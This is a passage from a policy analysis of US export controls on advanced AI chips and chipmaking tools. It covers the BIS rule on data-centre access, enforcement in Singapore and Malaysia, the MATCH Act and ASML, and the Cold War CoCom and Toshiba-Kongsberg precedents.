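The United Arab Emirates has separate terms, which BIS set in July. Chips going there still need a licence unless the recipient is on an approved list. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) reports that the list includes government agencies, eight American companies and, for 270 days, the Emirati AI company G42 and its affiliate Core42. After that, G42 and Core42 must become "U.S. companies" or apply for approval. BIS credited the UAE with a commitment to preventing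 diversion, but also cited its military partnership with the United States. The UAE reaffirmed a promise to match its own AI investments with investments in American infrastructure.

**Data centres anywhere outside the United States.** A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The limit also applies to companies from Macau and 21 other countries under a US arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the scores of all the chips involved. For the H100, the limit is

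12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the limit at 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which would fit in five 72-chip racks. This limit is low, since 757 H100s running for a year at 40% of their peak speed would perform about 9.4 × 10^24 operations, just under the European Union's 10^25 threshold for a single model.

BIS counts data centres together if they share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting its chips between buildings. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. BIS has partly covered this by separately interpreting its 2023 rules as requiring a licence if a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power.

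The supplier must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't say, the law presumes that the supplier knows about the forbidden use. The duty also continues after the sale. If an operator starts renting too much computing power to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips haven't moved. Operators that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule makes an exception for systems that only recommend products or content, like those that online shops and social media companies use.

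This part of the rule exempts data centres in the United States, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that it does not exempt American-owned operators abroad. The rule doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting a chip in Virginia, because the chip has never left the country. That looks odd for a policy meant to limit China's computing power, though American investigators can reach a data centre in Virginia without asking another government.

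The rule also tightens controls on chips that foreign factories make for other designers. A factory needs a licence to ship certain advanced chips anywhere if BIS has not approved or authorised the chips' designer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised, so those without approval face immediate disruption.

The weakest part of the rule may be its basis in American law. BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it doubted it already had that power. Congress hasn't passed the bill, and WilmerHale questions whether the existing statute authorises everything in the rule. BIS's reading of its 2023 rules is also a problem. It claims that they always covered a data centre's main Chinese customer, and it has told companies that broke them to report themselves, but many of those companies had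 relied on its earlier advice that renting out computing power was not an export. A data-centre operator may have a better chance of defeating the rule in an American court than a foreign government has under international law.

### One server in four jurisdictions

Suppose a Taiwanese firm assembles 125 servers with eight H100s each for a company in Singapore and ships them straight to a data centre in Malaysia. The Singaporean company then rents all of them to a Chinese AI developer. The 1,000 chips have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million, so both the shipment and the rental need American permission.

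| Step | Who can see it | Who can license it | Who can inspect | Who can punish a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly and shipment from Taiwan | Taiwan; the US through Nvidia's sales records | Taiwan and the US | Taiwan; the US with Taiwan's consent | Taiwan; the US if the firm has American assets or needs American goods |
| Purchase by the Singaporean company | Singapore, through company and bank records | The US | Singapore; the US with Singapore's consent | Singapore for fraud or false statements; the US by cutting off supplies |
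| Installation in Malaysia | Malaysia, through customs and electricity records | The US; Malaysia if the servers later leave | Malaysia; the US with Malaysia's consent | Malaysia under its own laws; the US by cutting off supplies |
| Rental to the Chinese developer | The operator; governments only through its records | The US | Malaysia and Singapore; the US with their consent | The US by cutting off the operator or the developer |

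The United States can license every step of the chip trade but can't inspect any of them on its own. Servers billed to Singapore may never enter the country. *Singapore can manage impact of US chip curbs on transhipments*, in The Business Times, reports that customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in the third quarter of 2024, while chips physically shipped there accounted for less than 1%. Even inspecting every container in Singapore's port would therefore miss nearly all of this trade.

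Malaysia is in a better position to find the servers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the country's trade minister has said data centres will have to disclose their AI processor imports and electricity use. Those disclosures would help inspectors notice if servers disappeared. They wouldn't show who was renting the servers, because a thousand chips use about the same power whether the customer is a Malaysian bank or a Chinese AI developer.

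Satellites would be little help with so few chips. The best evidence is the operator's own customer records, which an operator breaking the rules has reason to falsify. Even an honest operator could be wrong about who its customer is, because the Chinese developer might rent through a Singaporean company with a local director and complicated ownership.

China could inspect the developer's records or punish it, but has no reason to help enforce a rule directed against Chinese companies. The remaining option for the United States would be to put the developer on the Entity List.

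### What Singapore and Malaysia have agreed to do

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, responded to the new rule a day after its release. He said Singapore was "not here to implement or enforce the export controls of other countries", but expected companies to comply with them and would help American officials make checks, according to CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed*. This position lets Singapore cooperate without accepting that American law applies on its territory, and decide in each case what help to give.

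Singapore helped BIS by arranging an inspection of Megaspeed in June 2025. Its own police and customs had begun investigating several companies four months earlier for possible false declarations about server purchases, an offence under Singaporean law. One former Megaspeed executive received a stern warning and a ban on returning for giving the police inaccurate information, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Both are mild compared with the penalties available in an American export case. Wong also said that Singapore knows exactly how data centres use the chips that actually enter the country. If that is right, its records would be more useful to BIS than occasional visits.

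Since July 2025, Malaysian law has required a permit to export or tranship high-performance AI chips of American origin. The requirement can cover chips on their way to China, but it doesn't apply to a Chinese company that logs in from Shenzhen to use chips in Malaysia.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators to comply with the November rule and promised to inform all 117 approved projects once the requirements were clear. But according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, he said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants of its data centres had re-exported chips in breach of American rules, and needed shipping manifests before it could act. Singapore has also complained of getting little American help with its investigations. American agencies may have good reasons to withhold evidence, such as protecting intelligence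 sources or a criminal case, but they can hardly expect foreign prosecutors to bring charges without it.

Indonesia and Thailand are less able to help enforce US chip controls, even if they want to. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, Maria Monica Wihardja of the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore, says that Indonesia has no dedicated export control system and that Thailand has not fully put its own into effect. Indonesian officials who object to a re-export to China might therefore have no clear offence to charge.

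### Who bears the cost?

The rule is only weeks old, so the evidence about its effects is mostly predictions. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies in Singapore, told CNA that he expected months of delays for new projects with Chinese links. Lenders are also reluctant to finance a data centre if nobody can tell them when its chips will arrive. Hendrichs said some Malaysian deals had stalled even before the rule came out.

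Malaysia probably has the most to lose, since it built the most data-centre capacity in the region and some of the demand came from Chinese customers. Its data centres have attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, according to Head Topics. CNA, citing the UN's trade and development agency, gives a figure of $4 billion for the first three quarters of 2025, compared with $9 billion for Thailand. The two Malaysian figures seem to count different things, and neither is an estimate of losses. Judging by these figures, though, even a modest slowdown could cost the country billions of dollars.

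Singapore expects to cope with any loss of trade that passes through it. That trade may be growing quickly. Singapore's re-exports of integrated circuits were 73% higher in October than a year earlier, though this figure includes many chips that US export controls don't cover. Wong said he was more concerned about local companies and data centres that need chips for their own use.

The exemption for American companies makes this concern more serious. A Singaporean business can still rent AI computing from Amazon or Google, so it doesn't have to fall behind in using AI. But a telephone company, university or government that wants to own its chips must now ask Washington for permission, while its American competitors don't have to. Some of the business that local operators lose will go to American ones. BIS can defend the exemption on security grounds, because American parent companies are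 easier to investigate and punish, but host governments will still notice that it gives American companies a commercial advantage.

### How much depends on local consent?

The US government can stop a sale with very little consent from other countries. Nvidia won't ship without a required licence, and few manufacturers would risk losing access to American tools to supply one customer. This power comes from the supply chain more than from any accepted rule of jurisdiction, so it is strongest before the chips leave the factory and weakens once an operator has all the servers it wants.

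Inspection depends almost entirely on consent. The new duties on suppliers reduce this dependence a little, because Nvidia can demand records that BIS couldn't compel a Malaysian company to produce. But Nvidia can't search the building or question the operator's bank under oath, and it loses a customer if it finds something wrong. Only the host state can conduct a proper search, and unless it agrees to extradition, only its courts can imprison someone who stays there.

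The United States can press governments to cooperate. BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower status under its export rules. Liu Han-Wei, a law professor at Singapore Management University, told CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* that the rule places obligations on companies but raises expectations of their governments, which remain free to decide how to respond. Washington also gives easier access to governments it considers helpful, as the UAE's terms show.

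Pressure of this kind can lead a government to pass a permit law or invite inspectors. It is less likely to make a government trace owners and compare shipping records carefully, because a reluctant one can easily do that work badly. For now, Singapore and Malaysia want American chips and a reputation for clean trade, so they have their own reasons to help. If Singapore stopped allowing inspections, BIS would have to choose between approving sales of chips it couldn't check and refusing sales to a country it has praised for its cooperation.

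## How much depends on the few countries that supply chips and chipmaking tools?

Export controls block a sale only if every country that could supply the goods refuses. Only the Netherlands can supply the most advanced chipmaking machines, because ASML has no competitor, but two or more countries can supply most other tools. The MATCH Act, which the US Congress is close to passing, would give the Netherlands and Japan a few months to copy American controls on chipmaking tools, and would apply American rules to their companies if they didn't.

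### One refusal or several

If the Dutch government refuses an export licence for an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, a Chinese chipmaker cannot buy one from another country, whatever Japan or South Korea decides.

Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are an older generation that prints with longer-wavelength light. The most precise are immersion machines, which hold water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC uses models from both the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Nikon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. If the Netherlands refused to export these machines, buyers could therefore turn to Nikon, unless Japan refused too.

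Each extra supplier makes a ban less reliable. Suppose four states host companies that make the same tool, and each state holds the line with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all four hold is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66.

If four countries are suppliers and each independently upholds a ban with probability 0.9, a buyer still has about a one in three chance of finding a seller. With two suppliers, the ban holds with probability 0.81. For four suppliers to be as reliable together as one is alone, each would have to uphold the ban with probability 0.974.

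Real governments don't decide independently. American pressure on all of them at once makes them more likely to keep or drop the ban together, which raises the joint probability above 0.66. But when three states refuse to sell, the fourth has more to gain from selling, because it can supply all the customers they turned away. It may not have the factories to replace the other three, in which case some sales would get through but the ban would still limit supply.

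Economists call a good like this a weakest-link public good. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low island where each resident builds the sea wall along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, so the least careful resident determines how safe everyone is. With a best-shot good, only the most successful effort counts, as when several missile-defense batteries fire at one incoming missile. Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applied the distinction to global problems. Eradicating smallpox required every country to eliminate it, while a single country could deflect an asteroid for everyone.

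Chipmaking tools involve both kinds of problem. Countries that make rival tools are in the position of Hirshleifer's islanders. Countries that make different parts of the same tool are more like the missile batteries, because any one of them can stop production. ASML buys its optics from Zeiss in Germany and gets light sources from Cymer, its own subsidiary in California. If the Netherlands, Germany and the United States each had only an even chance of refusing, and nobody else made the parts, the chance that at least one would refuse is

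1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.875.

If the American government cannot persuade the Dutch to withhold a machine, it can threaten to withhold the machine's American-made parts. That threat can fail if another country supplies the same kind of part. Japan's Gigaphoton also makes lasers for DUV machines, so the United States might need Japan's help to cut off the supply.

### What the supplier states can legally do

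The main supplier countries could legally restrict more exports than they do. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, an early 2025 survey by a Washington think tank, found that these countries can generally require licences for chips and tools that aren't on any internationally agreed list. They mostly lack the broader American powers, such as the foreign direct product rule and the Entity List.

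The Dutch power comes from Article 9 of the European Union's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands has no equivalent of the Entity List, so it would have to use sanctions law to single out a buyer such as SMIC. Japan relies on its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. It keeps a list of foreign buyers, but the list covers only those involved with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

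South Korea and Taiwan can also restrict named buyers, although their powers are narrower than Washington's. South Korea matters most for high-bandwidth memory. Two of the three producers are Korean and the third is American, so a ban needs both governments. Taiwan has gone further than the other allies. According to CSIS, it has a partial version of China-wide controls on advanced chipmaking, and in June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own control list. Because TSMC makes nearly all advanced logic chips, a Taiwanese refusal to supply a buyer has almost as much effect on AI processors as a Dutch refusal has on EUV machines.

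Servicing is harder to control than sales because an engineer already in China can recalibrate a machine without anything crossing a border. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep engineers at Chinese factories full time to calibrate machines and replace worn parts, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* Most of these engineers are Chinese and work for local offices or subcontractors.

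The United States uses its "US persons" rule to control what American citizens and companies do abroad. In October 2022 it extended the rule to any support for advanced chip production in China. Its allies generally have no equivalent, although they could control the spare parts and software that an engineer needs from abroad. ChinaTalk reports that the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service machines in China that those companies could no longer sell there.

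### How the Dutch and Japanese controls came about

Because ASML was the only supplier of EUV chipmaking machines, the United States needed to persuade only the Dutch government to stop the first sale to China. ASML was about to ship the machine in 2019, and the United States could not forbid the sale itself because American parts made up too little of the machine's value. Instead, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X. The export licence lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine.

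When the United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022, an American official admitted that the controls would lose their effect over time if other countries didn't join. The Biden administration then negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan, and the three governments reportedly reached a deal in early 2023. Japan and the Netherlands both introduced controls that year, without naming China as the target. Japan placed licence requirements on 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July. The Dutch government issued a regulation in June that covered the better DUV machines and took effect in September.

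In September 2024 the Dutch took over licensing for two older immersion machines, the 1970i and 1980i, which until then had needed an American licence. amuse on X presents this as proof that flexible pressure works. It could equally support the MATCH Act's sponsors, since the Dutch were responding to an earlier American claim of authority over the machines.

This gradual approach gave Chinese companies time to stock up on chipmaking equipment. They accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. By one estimate, the stock of DUV machines in Chinese factories has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to 340 or more. Many make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, but SMIC uses some to make Huawei's AI processors, exposing each wafer several times to print finer patterns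 than one exposure could. Only about 40% of the resulting chips work, compared with the usual 80%, so SMIC needs twice as many wafers for the same output.

### What the MATCH Act would do

Members of both parties introduced the bill in April 2026. The original text, U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), would work in four steps:

1. Within 60 days, American officials list the tools that China and other "countries of concern" cannot make in high volume at comparable quality. All immersion DUV machines go on the list automatically. Officials also list the factories that make advanced chips.
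2. They ask allied supplier countries to stop selling the listed tools anywhere in China and to stop supplying or servicing the listed factories.
3. After 150 days, they either certify to Congress that every ally has done so or name the ones that have not. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps.
4. They then apply American controls to exports from the countries they have named.

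The countrywide ban matters because controls on particular factories are easy to evade. A Chinese chipmaker can buy a machine through a front company or for a plant that makes older chips, then move it. The bill exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as the memory plants of Samsung and SK Hynix.

A committee version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gives allies 240 days, with a possible 60 more. It replaces a flat policy of denial with a presumption of denial, which leaves officials some room to approve a licence. An ally can write different rules if they have "the same practical effect" as the American ones. If it later weakens them, even just by granting licences more generously, the United States has 60 days to bring back its own controls. According to amuse on X, the Senate's version keeps the original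 150 days, with up to 90 more. Both versions of the House text expire after five years.

The bill would apply to foreign tools through their American content. It lowers the usual 25% threshold for controlled American parts to zero for these sales. It also covers any product containing a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. CSIS concluded that a similar rule from December 2024 treated effectively every chip on earth as American. A modern lithography machine contains many chips, so ASML could not avoid the controls by replacing its Californian light sources.

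The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act on 22 April (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026), but the bill then stalled until the Megaspeed scandal revived it. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. He was the last leader whose approval it needed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the MATCH Act will probably become law. The same package includes two bills on AI chips. One would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would require exported chips to have a way of revealing their location or monitoring inventories.

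In one concession by the negotiators, the law would let companies such as ASML service restricted tools in China with American permission, instead of forbidding it outright. A president who wanted to go easy on ASML could therefore grant that permission. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, expects the White House to have discretion over the toughest provisions generally.

### What the allies and China say

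The Dutch government considers the US MATCH Act's reach into other countries "unacceptable", according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The government would rather decide licences case by case under Dutch law. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said the US "is not the boss of Veldhoven", where ASML has its headquarters.

Other European governments have backed the Dutch. The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, told Washington that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". France's trade minister promised the EU would respond if the law hurt European companies, according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. Sefcovic had also privately asked ministers to be discreet to avoid provoking Washington, according to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, drawing on Politico's reporting.

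Japan has been much quieter. Digi24 reports that Japanese officials and companies worry about the breadth of the bill but hope that lobbying will remove the harshest parts. Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon could lose sales. The Japanese government may also be content to let the Dutch lead the opposition, since any concession they win would probably apply to Japan too.

China has called the proposal "technological terrorism". In November its foreign ministry described American restrictions as "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised to protect Chinese interests, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that China has also adopted decrees this year under which foreign companies could face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to obey another country's sanctions. ASML could therefore break Chinese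 law if it stopped servicing a machine because of American law.

### ASML's exposure

Chinese customers accounted for €9.52 billion of ASML's sales in 2025, or 29.1%. The company expects that share to fall to about 20% in 2026, partly because China's surge in buying has slowed. JPMorgan estimates that the proposed controls would cut ASML's expected 2028 revenue by 10%.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full servicing ban could reduce revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%, according to IO+. On 2025 sales of €32.7 billion, the lost revenue would be €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion. ASML's service revenue in China is usually estimated at only $1 billion to $1.5 billion, so Dassen's figure probably includes machines that Chinese customers would stop buying if nobody could maintain them. Now that negotiators have replaced the ban with a permit requirement, the loss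 will depend on how many permits Washington grants.

ASML would probably obey the American rules. It gets essential parts from the United States and sells machines to American chipmakers, so a fine or a loss of supplies could cost it more than the Chinese market is worth. But the United States also depends on ASML. Intel designed its upcoming 14A manufacturing process to use ASML's newest EUV machines, and Elon Musk's planned chip factory in Texas is set to use the same process. If the American government cut off ASML's parts, it would soon damage its own chip industry. Peter Wennink, a former head of ASML, has complained that Europe makes too little use of this leverage.

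### Closing the gaps

The bill's sponsors argue that China uses the differences between allied rules to get tools that at least one ally wants to withhold. They also argue that the current rules are unfair to American toolmakers, which cannot sell to or service certain Chinese factories. Allied companies have taken over some of that business, according to *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026). Servicing in China can bring in up to a quarter of an allied toolmaker's income, according to ChinaTalk.

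The servicing gap is real, and the Dutch and Japanese governments have had years to close it. The evidence that allied companies have taken sales from American firms is weaker. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, found that five leading toolmakers raised their sales to Chinese state-owned companies from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024. The five include American companies, so the increase doesn't show that ASML and Tokyo Electron grew at their American rivals' expense. It does show that the controls left a great deal uncovered.

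The fairness argument also counts against the United States. Washington approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of H200 chips to China in return for a share of the revenue, while asking the Dutch to give up sales of machines that make slower chips. The ban on Blackwell chips would make the American position more consistent, but the president could still allow H200 sales.

Opponents reply that a wider ban would speed up China's efforts to replace foreign tools. According to Hindustan Times, the broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers made more than a quarter of sales in their home market in 2026, up from less than 10% five years earlier. Controls and Chinese subsidies probably both contributed to this increase, and it is hard to tell how much of it would have happened without the controls. China's government has wanted its own chip industry for decades and would not abandon the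 project if ASML kept selling.

How soon China could manage without foreign suppliers depends on the tool. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese etching and deposition tools are already at or near the standard that advanced chips require. If foreign ones were banned, Tokyo Electron and the American toolmakers would lose sales, and China might be delayed only a little. In lithography, China has no substitute for foreign machines that is proven in volume production. The sponsors' case is therefore much stronger for immersion DUV machines than for the other tools, and only the Netherlands and Japan would have to agree to ban them. The House committee moved toward a narrower ban when it dropped blanket restrictions on one kind of etching tool, but its version still covers far more than lithography.

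Estimates of what a servicing ban would do vary widely. Some experts think China's most advanced tools would stop working within a year. IO+ estimates that factories' yields would start to fall after 12 to 18 months. But Chinese chipmakers could hire ASML's local engineers, buy unauthorised spare parts and try lasers from a domestic firm, Beijing RSLaser. They could also take machines apart to learn how to copy them, which they have less reason to do while ASML keeps them running. Some machines would probably fail and others would keep running, but less well. Under a permission requirement, Washington could test the effect by refusing permits for a few advanced factories before going further.

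A ban could also hurt buyers who have nothing to do with AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and it needs DUV machines to make more. The White House has reportedly asked Congress to spare older chips for this reason. But the same machine can make both older and advanced chips, so an exemption would need inspectors to check what each factory was making, and China would have to let them in.

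### Does coercion weaken consent?

ChinaTalk doubts that the MATCH Act would do lasting harm to American alliances. European governments stayed in NATO after Trump threatened to annex Greenland, and they are unlikely to leave over export licences. The 1982 pipeline dispute is an imperfect precedent, because European leaders then thought their energy security was at stake, whereas the MATCH Act threatens company revenue and follows several years of talks.

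This argument is persuasive about the alliance as a whole but less so about export controls, because a government can remain a loyal ally and still do less to enforce a rule it resents. Washington can make ASML comply because the company has so much to lose, but it cannot make Dutch officials volunteer intelligence about a suspicious buyer or agree quickly to control the next important tool. Reiners also points out that European governments don't share Washington's wish to hold back Chinese AI, partly because Chinese models give European customers an alternative to American ones. Without a shared purpose, their cooperation might depend entirely on the threat of sanctions.

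Coercion can also rule out better bargains. amuse on X describes a hypothetical Dutch offer to stop servicing the best machines at several advanced Chinese factories immediately, and to let Washington verify it, in return for keeping case-by-case licences for older plants. An American president might reasonably prefer that to a broader ban that took effect much later, but under the MATCH Act he could accept it only if it had the same practical effect as the American controls. The Act's sponsors would answer that years of flexible bargaining left the gaps open, and that a deadline gives the Dutch a reason to make such an offer.

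### Deciding alone under pressure

The Dutch government has to choose between matching the American controls itself and waiting to see whether Washington imposes them. Call the lost sales L. If the Netherlands acts by choice, it also risks Chinese retaliation, R. If it waits, and the United States enforces the law with probability q, it loses the same sales plus S, the cost of American penalties and of losing control over its own licences. Waiting is cheaper when

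q × (L + S) < L + R.

Suppose, for illustration, that L is €3 billion, S is €2 billion and R is €1 billion. The Netherlands should then wait unless it thinks the chance of enforcement is above 4/5, or 80%. If China would retaliate just as hard after a forced cut-off, R belongs on both sides and the figure falls to 4/6, or about 67%. This second assumption may well be better, since China's rare-earth controls hit European companies in 2025 even though Beijing was responding to American trade measures.

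By this reasoning, a threat that the president seems reluctant to carry out gives the Dutch little reason to act. White House officials have reportedly told Brussels that the bill was Congress's idea and that they didn't want it. Sjoerdsma has already said that his government would ask the administration not to enforce it. But if the bill became law this month, it would last until December 2031, almost three years into the next presidency, so ASML has to plan for a president who might enforce it fully.

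The calculation leaves out the security benefit of the controls, which is their purpose. A Dutch government that believed Chinese AI threatened the Netherlands would have grounds to restrict ASML even if the United States made no threats. Because ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, the government could also be confident that restricting them would work. Restricting DUV machines could lose the Dutch billions in sales and still achieve nothing if Japan kept selling its own, so the government has good reason to want Tokyo's commitment first.

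As the only supplier, the Netherlands also takes the blame alone. China can punish it for refusing a sale, and the United States can punish it for allowing one. This helps explain why the Dutch tried to persuade other EU members to adopt similar controls after 2023, and why Sjoerdsma now describes the MATCH Act as a "European problem". For now, though, the Dutch government decides on ASML's licences, and the prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

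## What can states achieve by agreeing on common lists and enforcing them separately?

If the Dutch government wants Japan to commit to restricting a chipmaking machine before it does so itself, it could seek that commitment through a multilateral regime, in which members agree on common lists and each country enforces them separately. Western governments have coordinated most of their export controls this way since 1950. Members have often agreed on what to control, but the regimes have had little power over a member that applies the controls badly.

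### How CoCom worked

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in Paris in January 1950 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union and other communist states. By 1987 its members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. No treaty bound them, and *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes CoCom as a "gentlemen's agreement" with a permanent staff of about a dozen and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year.

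CoCom's members kept three lists, covering nuclear items, weapons, and industrial goods with military uses. A company that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc applied to its own government. If the government favoured the sale, it usually had to ask CoCom for an exception, which any other member could block. Members had 18 days to decide, plus two more weeks if they couldn't agree. Governments could decide alone on items in the less sensitive half of the industrial list.

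CoCom members could veto each other's sales, but the veto worked only when a government reported the sale. In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Washington refused, then changed its mind because similar presses were available from France. The French had exported such presses without asking CoCom. Because they never admitted it, CoCom turned the American request down, and Cyril Bath lost the order even though it had followed the rules.

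The need for unanimity also made it hard to take items off the lists. *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, written by a US National Academies panel in 1987, warned that one member's objection could preserve a control that other members no longer believed in and might enforce laxly. The panel still considered CoCom reasonably effective. It thought the system was weakest on exports to countries outside the regime, because few members checked what happened to the goods. CoCom's own review had listed Singapore and Malaysia, the two countries now at the centre of the Megaspeed case, among those with few or no controls.

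### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

An American spy ring led by John Walker told the Soviet Union that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. To make quieter propellers, the Soviets needed machine tools that could cut very large blades smoothly. In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company, which brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba Corporation.

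Toshiba Machine sold the Soviets four milling machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high and could work along nine axes at once, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computers that guided them.

CoCom barred the sale of machine tools with three or more independent axes to the Soviet bloc, so Toshiba told Japan's trade ministry that its machines had two axes and were going to an electricity utility in Leningrad. Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its computers were for simpler machines. Both governments approved the exports, and the equipment went to a shipyard instead. Toshiba later sold four smaller machines for $10.7 million by calling them drilling machines.

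These false descriptions kept the sales from reaching CoCom. A two-axis machine needed no exception, so other members had no chance to object, and detection depended on an official in Tokyo or Oslo checking the application. Wrubel reports that Japan had 30 people handling 200,000 licences a year, but 20 of them were added only after the case became public. At that volume, the original ten would each have had to handle about 80 applications every working day, or one every six minutes. Norway had six licensing officials, while the United States had 620 people working on export controls.

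Accounts differ on how the scheme was discovered. By one account, a Wako Koeki employee tried to blackmail the companies and then wrote to CoCom. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from clues.

*The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article by a CIA officer who worked on the matter, includes a chronology of what followed. American officials raised their suspicions with Japan in the first half of 1986 and again that December. Japan rejected them both times, the second time relying on information from Toshiba. The Americans then presented their evidence at a CoCom meeting in January 1987. Norway had begun a serious investigation by March, but Japan denied the charge again. Japan started investigating only in April, when the American press had the story and Congress was paying attention, and admitted the breach by July.

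### Punishment and reform

Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, a penalty that King's College London puts at more than $100 million. In the criminal case, a Tokyo court fined the company only $15,000, about 0.05% of the value of the two orders, and gave two executives suspended sentences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*. The government had tightened the law in 1987, before the verdict, raising the maximum prison term from three years to five and letting the trade ministry restrict exports for security as well as economic reasons.

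Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. It also proposed extending the time limit for prosecutions from two years to ten, because some employees had escaped charges under the existing limit.

Some Toshiba employees had justified the sales by saying that other countries broke the rules too, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Norwegian police soon found evidence of this. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reports that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years. Only West Germany's government responded to Norway's requests for help, and CoCom had no power to make the others hand over evidence.

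Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios on the Capitol lawn. The Senate voted to bar all imports from Toshiba and Kongsberg for two to five years. The Reagan administration objected that one member's sanctions could make others less willing to take part in CoCom. Large American companies also lobbied against the ban because they needed Toshiba's parts.

The final law, passed in August 1988, was milder. National Archives' *Executive Order 12661* (1988) barred US government agencies from buying from either group for three years, with some exceptions, but banned imports only from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company. Norway had already closed the trading company, and Toshiba Corporation could keep selling televisions to Americans.

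Congress probably did more than CoCom to make Japan investigate, since the Japanese government had rejected the evidence until the story became public. Confronting Norway's government at a CoCom meeting seems to have been enough to make it investigate. Both countries had begun their reforms before the sanctions became law, so the sanctions didn't prompt the reforms, though the threat of sanctions may have helped.

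One could see Japan as a free rider that kept the profits and left its allies to bear the damage, but the numbers don't fit that explanation very well. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ran from $1 billion to $100 billion. Toshiba's two orders were worth $28.1 million, so even at the lowest estimate the sales brought in only

28.1 / 1,000 = 2.8%

of what they cost. If Japan bore more than that share of the damage, it lost from the sales. Norway's ambassador said the harm to his own country was very severe, because Soviet submarines shadowed its coast. The companies profited, but their governments had little reason to want these sales. They had too few officials, weak penalties and too much trust in large national companies.

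More staff and tougher penalties can fix those problems. The incentives may be worse with AI chips, because the sums are much larger and a host state can't easily see how the computing power might harm its own security. Megaspeed and its affiliates alone imported Nvidia hardware worth over 160 times as much as Toshiba's two orders.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

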